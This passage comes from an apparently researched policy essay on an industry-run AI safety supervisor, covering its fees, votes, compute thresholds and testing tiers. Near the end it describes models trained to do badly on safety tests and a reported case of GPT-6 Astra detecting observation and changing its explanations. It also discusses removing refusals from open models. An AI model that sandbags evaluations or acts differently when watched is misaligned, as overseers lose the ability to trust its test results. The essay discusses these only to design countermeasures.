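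Google protects secrets more simply, by limiting auditors to standard documents and sending their final reports to FARO in confidence. This would leave less for a spy to steal, but auditors might miss more problems. It would be better to let inspectors study the model on the developer's own computers and take away only their conclusions. The supervisor would then hold no models that could be stolen, though it would still need to protect its notes.

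Dividing the work among several evaluators has a similar tradeoff. A thief who broke into one would get only part of the information, but could choose the one with the weakest security.

A government tester would attract the same spies, but it would have more experience with classified material and may find it easier to get clearances for its staff. Google and Thomas both expect a private body to need staff who can see classified information, so it would depend on the government for clearances anyway.

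### Models from abroad

American law can apply to a foreign company that sells its model in the United States, but it can't easily stop someone from downloading a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. This problem already exists. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot surprised investors with Kimi K3, which nearly equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn.

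Thomas concentrates on the businesses between a foreign developer and its American customers. Cloud companies and resellers couldn't offer a version of a closed foreign model until the supervisor had certified it. For models with published weights, the supervising agency would keep a register of those that had passed publicly funded tests. A business could use an open-weight model only if it was registered, and would have to declare that it hadn't removed the safeguards or made the model more dangerous.

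This should work fairly well for banks and hospitals, which have lawyers and want to avoid penalties, but it would do little to stop a criminal who runs the model on his own machines. Thomas accepts that a determined user will get around it, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That argument is good for everyday accidents but weaker for biological weapons, because a single determined user could do enormous harm with them.

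ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why China would listen to an American standards body. Kahn suggests that strict American standards might spread anyway, the way many countries rely on the American drug regulator's decisions. But a country building a model for its own army wouldn't need access to the American market.

The designs also differ on whether foreigners should help run the supervisor. The Council on Foreign Relations writers would reserve seats for allied governments, because they expect those governments to distrust a body funded by American industry. Thomas would give foreign companies no vote, partly because their staff couldn't get the clearances needed for sensitive tests. These positions could be reconciled by letting allied governments help write public standards without seeing classified results, while still giving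 their companies no vote.

Google and Thomas both favour eventual agreements in which countries recognise one another's tests, so that each country could test its own developers. A government regulator would face the same limits abroad as a private body, but it could negotiate these agreements itself, while a private body would need the government to do it.

### Why not use a government agency?

Since many of these objections apply to any supervisor, the case for an industry body depends on whether it would do the work better than a government agency. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an agency the same advantages, including high salaries, money from the industry and faster procedures for writing rules, but he doubts that it would. He puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't pay civil servants that much. The federal testing centre's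 whole budget of $10 million would pay for about ten such engineers.

Pay is a strong argument for hiring privately, but it doesn't settle who should have the power to block a model. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could license testers who earn market salaries and still decide for itself whether to block a model. Thomas's design would leave more decisions to the private body, and the agency overseeing it would need enough experts to judge those decisions. He would create that agency by taking the model testers out of the federal centre and making them a separate part of the Commerce Department. Developers could easily outspend the agency, so it would need a protected budget as much as the private body would.

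All the compulsory schemes need a statute. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes one more likely, though Stanton thinks the White House may resist. Thomas proposes starting earlier, with a voluntary agreement among developers. The president could sponsor the agreement under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence, and protect it from antitrust claims. The new body would draft testing guidelines, the federal centre would approve them, and agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed them.

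That would give the Standards Authority, or something like it, a government check that its founders' current plan lacks. It would also let the first companies to join write rules that could last for years. Thomas presents this as a reason for developers to take part, but a company that arrives later might object to it.

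## What would such a body mean for small labs?

The companies that set up a supervisory body write its first rules, and most small labs would probably join later or not at all. Axios observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". According to Ya Libnan, David Sacks made the same objection to Amodei's plan and added that it wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

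Amodei had answered a similar accusation in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. He also said the effect of regulation depends on its content. For a small lab, that includes how the supervisor charges for its work.

### A flat price falls hardest on the smallest

Suppose a safety review costs $5 million no matter who built the model. The table uses invented figures for two labs to compare this flat charge with a levy on computing power that raises the same total.

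| | Small lab | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Part of it spent on computing power | $30 million | $12 billion |
| Flat charge | $5 million, or 10% of budget | $5 million, or 0.025% of budget |
| Levy of about 0.083% on computing power | About $25,000, or 0.05% of budget | About $9,975,000, or 0.05% of budget |

As a share of its budget, the small lab pays 400 times as much as the large one under the flat charge. The levy makes these shares equal and roughly doubles the large lab's bill.

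The large lab's bill also grows with the number of small labs. If there were ten small labs instead of one, the reviews would cost $55 million in total. Each small lab would pay a levy of about $134,000, and the large one would pay nearly $54 million. The large lab could afford that, but it would be paying for its competitors' reviews, so it would have a reason to push for fewer or cheaper ones.

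A levy covers only what the supervisor spends. The lab's own engineers still have to prepare documents, answer questions and fix problems. If this work made up half of the $5 million, the small lab would still spend $2.5 million, or 5% of its budget. The supervisor could reduce this cost by asking for fewer documents and doing more of the testing itself.

Waiting for a review costs money too. A lab with an annual budget of $50 million spends about $4 million in 30 days, the longest review in Hassabis's plan. Its staff can do other work in the meantime, but if the new model is its only product, the delay may hurt more than the fee. A large lab can sell its older models while it waits.

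### Votes, secrets and the badge

A supervisor can count votes by firm or by size, and either method can leave some firms unrepresented. Small firms far outnumber large ones at FINRA, so they could win every industry seat if each firm had one vote per seat. If votes were proportional to revenue, the large firms could probably win every industry seat instead. FINRA prevents both outcomes by reserving seats for each size of firm.

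A body for AI developers would start with more large members than small ones. If six large labs and three small ones all voted for every seat, the large labs could win every seat. Thomas wants the entry threshold to include startups that develop new models, so that the body represents their interests. But a startup that is always outvoted has little influence, so it needs a reserved seat as well as a vote.

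Small firms have reserved seats at FINRA, but people still disagree about whether it treats them more harshly than large firms. CSG Law's figures for 2025 imply roughly one formal action for every 28 small firms, but they can't settle the question without the rate for large firms and how often each group breaks the rules. An AI supervisor could publish those rates itself from the first year.

Under Thomas's plan, companies that deploy open-weight models would follow the supervising agency's rules without taking part in the industry body. A startup that adapts a downloaded model for hospitals, for example, would have no vote in the body but would still pay the levy through the price of computing power.

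Inspectors borrowed from rivals are especially risky for a small lab, because its most valuable asset may be a single training method. A large rival that learned the method could use it with hundreds of times more computing power, perhaps before the small lab released anything. The small lab would have trouble proving the leak and might not be able to afford a lawsuit. Thomas would use full-time staff for inspections and let members lend employees only to the committees that draft technical rules. This would remove most of the danger, as long as the committees don't see results from named labs.

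An exemption can also hurt a small lab. Hassabis would exempt startups and academic systems from testing, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. He also expects developers to want the tests, because being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset". An exempt lab wouldn't have that asset, and it would lose customers if hospitals or insurers began to require testing, as governments require ICoCA membership. A small lab therefore needs the right to volunteer for a test at a price it can afford, and to appeal if the body turns it away. Outsiders should hear that appeal, because the NASD's committees delayed applications from brokers their members disliked.

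### What open-model developers have been offered

The role of open-model developers in the planned Standards Authority is not yet settled. According to 李, many would be outside its first round of evaluations, but its standards could apply to them later if their models reached its threshold for ability. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will find it hard to help write its standards.

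These developers would initially save money by staying out of the first round, but they could later have to meet standards designed for closed models, which their owners can change or withdraw after release.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview of a White House framework for reviewing frontier models largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the government to publish the framework. A company that has read the rules can start preparing, while competitors that haven't must guess what the rules require. Publishing them is probably the cheapest way to protect small labs.

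Companies outside the Standards Authority can also write standards through other groups. One of these, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had more than 120 members when it proposed its SAFE guidelines in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Rival guidelines would make it harder for three companies to set the standards for everyone, but they could also force a small lab to pay for two sets of checks if its customers trusted different guidelines.

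Developers and investors who favour open models give different reasons for resisting strict rules. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. The venture capital firm a16z focuses on cost, saying that many proposals meant to spare "Little Tech" still impose duties designed for much larger companies. It favours thresholds based on revenue. a16z invests in startups and gains if they escape regulation, but its criticism of particular thresholds may still be right.

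Others doubt the large developers' motives. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe accepts that many people in these companies sincerely worry about safety, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers want to slow down just as Chinese models are undercutting their prices. She thinks they have both safety concerns and commercial anxiety.

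If she is right, a company could support a good rule partly for a bad reason. The large developers' motives therefore do not reliably show whether a rule is needed, but they are a good reason not to let those developers decide which competitors it covers.

### How long a size exemption stays safe

Exempting small labs solves the cost problem but creates a safety risk, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of its developer. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

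People already take open-weight models and remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests, which the field calls "abliterating" them. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that this doesn't make a model more capable, but that the model will then answer questions it would have refused. Defenders say the practice helps security researchers understand how AI behaves. Flick finds this plausible but thinks the potential for harm outweighs this benefit.

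How soon this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September that the gap between leading closed American models and open-weight ones had narrowed to just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware.

Suppose a leading developer's model first becomes able to give serious help with a biological weapon on 1 January. If the four-month gap holds for that ability, an open-weight model will have it in early May. A supervisor that exempts the open model's developer has until then to change its rules. If the change takes six months, the new rule will take effect in July, two months too late. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

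Four months is only one estimate of the general gap, and the delay for a particular danger could be shorter or longer. Some leading open-weight models come from big companies that a size exemption wouldn't cover. A small lab training its own model from scratch would probably be further behind, but four months is a reasonable planning figure for a small lab that downloads a leading open-weight model and modifies it.

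Amodei proposes testing models near the frontier more rigorously than models behind it. In a post archived by The Code, he argues that this helps challengers, and that Anthropic's preferred way of pacing AI development would slow the very best models without holding back companies that are catching up. This divides the burden fairly, but it's only partly right about the danger, because a model that can help make a weapon is still dangerous when a better one exists.

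There is still a good case for giving followers a cheaper test, because by then the supervisor knows what to look for. Suppose a review costs $5 million, of which $4 million is for designing the test and $1 million is for running it. Reviewing ten labs with the same test would cost $14 million, compared with $50 million if the supervisor designed a new test for each one. Defenders may also have used the four months to fix the weaknesses the first model exposed.

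### Where to draw the line

Most proposals sort developers by how much computing they used to train a model, by how much money they have, or by both. They measure computing in operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Thomas's proposal would cover any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold he says only a handful of models on the market reach.

Anthropic's framework sets a lower compute threshold, 10²⁵ operations. According to The Decoder, it would cover developers above that threshold only if they also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei describes California's SB 53 as exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

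The next table applies these tests to four imaginary developers.

| Developer | Any model above 10²⁵ | Thomas's 10²⁶ | Anthropic's combined test | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab: 3 × 10²⁵ operations, $20 million revenue, $50 million on research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rich startup: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, no revenue, $800 million on research | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
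| Large company with a second-rank model: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $2 billion AI revenue | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Leading developer: 10²⁷ operations, $20 billion AI revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The hardest case is a startup with plenty of investor money. Its model is well above Thomas's line and it could afford a review, but neither of the tests that depend on wealth would cover it. Revenue is a good measure of what a company can pay, but it can badly understate what a well-funded company can build. Hassabis's plan also has trouble with this case, because it exempts startups but covers every frontier-class model, open or closed.

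Sacks's criticism applies best to the first column. In October he said that a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he pointed out that 10²⁵ operations is about 100 times less than the leading models use. He would be right to worry if the bill relied on the 10²⁵ threshold alone, but a lab with a $50 million budget would have little to fear if the bill kept the wealth test in Anthropic's framework.

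Thomas argues that taking part costs very little compared with frontier computing. Suppose one dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations. Training a model at his threshold of 10²⁶ operations then costs $100 million, so a $5 million review adds 5%. At 10²⁵ operations, training costs $10 million and the same review adds 50%. His argument therefore holds fairly well at his own threshold, but reviews would have to be cheaper for it to hold at a lower one.

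Any fixed compute threshold also works less well over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, training at 10²⁵ operations would cost $2.5 million after four years instead of $10 million. Many more startups would cross the threshold, and the supervisor would spend more time on harmless models. Better training methods would also let developers build dangerous models with fewer operations, and the supervisor would miss more of them because some would fall below the threshold.

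Thomas therefore wants the threshold to change and eventually be replaced by a test of what models can do. He would leave these decisions to the supervising agency, because the industry body's largest members could gain from a low threshold, which makes their small competitors pay, or from a high one, which keeps those competitors from voting.

### A membership with separate duties, fees and votes

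Small labs would fare better if the body didn't use a single threshold to set duties, fees and votes. A lab's duties could depend on how dangerous its models are, and its fees on its size. Labs of similar size could elect representatives to vote for them. The body's own staff, rather than its members, would do all the testing.

Developers would run a short standard test on every model that cost them at least $1 million to train. This low threshold would still exempt students and hobbyists. The test results would place each developer in one of three tiers, based on its most dangerous model.

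| Tier | What the short test finds | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | No sign of a dangerous ability | Report incidents, and repeat the test after big changes |
| Standard review | An ability that the body already knows to be dangerous | Let staff run the existing full test, and fix serious problems before release |
| Full review | Abilities that may go beyond any model tested so far | Help staff design new tests, allow inspection of internal use, and accept continuous monitoring |

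Fees would ignore the tiers. The following examples apply a 0.2% levy on computing power.

| Imaginary developer | Spending on computing power | Tier | Yearly levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab with a bookkeeping assistant | $30 million | Screening | $60,000 |
| Small lab with a powerful biology model | $30 million | Standard review | $60,000 |
| Retailer with hundreds of small custom models | $200 million | Screening | $400,000 |
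| Leading developer | $12 billion | Full review | $24 million |

The biology lab gets a much more thorough inspection than the bookkeeping lab but pays the same, because a lab that had to pay for its own inspection would have a reason to hide what its model could do. The review would still take up the biology lab's staff time, so the body could lend it an engineer to help prepare.

Sacks worries about the retailer, but it wouldn't need a separate review for each custom model. A model built on a tested one could keep the earlier result unless the changes weakened its safeguards or added a dangerous ability.

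On a board with ten industry governors, like FINRA's, large labs could elect four and small labs four. Companies that deploy or adapt open models could elect the last two, which would give them the vote they lack under Thomas's plan. Neither the large labs nor the small ones would then have the five votes his rules require to block an independent governor.

Most small members would be in the Screening tier, so the governors elected to the four small-lab seats might care little about the burden of a full inspection. Reserving two of those seats for small labs in the higher tiers would help, once there were enough such labs to hold a real election.

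Buyers would need to understand the badge, since a lab in the Full review tier isn't safer than one in the Screening tier. The badge should state in plain words what the staff tested and when, and any lab should be able to request the test it describes. The body could reserve a fifth of its testing slots for small labs, so that a few big launches couldn't take every slot.

### Firms that split up or stay just below the line

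A large developer would save nothing on fees by splitting up. If it became 400 companies that each spent $30 million on computing power, each would pay $60,000, and together they would still pay $24 million. But it could gain many votes, because the 400 new small members could win every seat reserved for small labs. The body would therefore have to count companies with the same owner as one member and put that member in the large group.

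Partial ownership is harder to deal with, because a startup may depend on a large developer that has invested in it. Thomas relies on independent governors to outvote groups of companies that own shares in one another. The body could also put a small lab in the large members' voting group if a large member owned more than, say, 20% of the lab.

Instead of splitting the company, developers could split a model's training between firms. One firm might use 9 × 10²⁵ operations and sell the result to another, which adds 9 × 10²⁵ more. Neither firm would reach Thomas's threshold, but the finished model would be well past it. Counting all of a model's training would close this loophole, but it would also cover a startup that spends $10,000 adapting a huge open model. The tier design avoids that problem because the startup would inherit the model's earlier test results.

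Staff should test open-weight models with their refusals removed, and base each model's tier on what it can do in that state. Anyone can remove the refusals after downloading the model, so a test result that depends on them means little.

A developer could also stop training just short of a threshold. Under a single threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer that planned to use 1.01 × 10²⁶ could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and avoid every duty by giving up about 2% of the training. Under the tier design, the model would take the same short test either way, and finishing the training would add only about $4,000 to the levy, again assuming that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations.

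Developers would then have a reason to cheat on the short test. They could train their models to do badly on it, or add a dangerous ability in a later update. A model might also detect the test without its developer's help. Tom's Hardware reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra began to detect when it was being watched and changed its explanations accordingly. Staff would need secret versions of the test, and outsiders would need to repeat some tests without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

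A few developers will find ways around any written rule. A specialised biology model might also be dangerous even if it cost less than $1 million to train. Thomas would let the supervisor designate newcomers that had plainly arranged their business to avoid the rules, and the same power could cover unusually dangerous small models. That power could also be used against an unpopular competitor, so the government agency should decide each designation, publish its reasons and allow a quick appeal.

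Foreign competition would remain a problem for small American labs. Thomas's plan would give foreign open-weight models a free test, and a small American lab could fairly ask for the same, since it may be competing with those models on price.

All of this is easier with a statute. Without one, the Standards Authority couldn't impose a levy, so its founders would have to agree to pay for their smaller competitors' tests. 李 reported in September that the founders had not yet settled the membership rules, so they could still offer small labs free testing and seats on the board.
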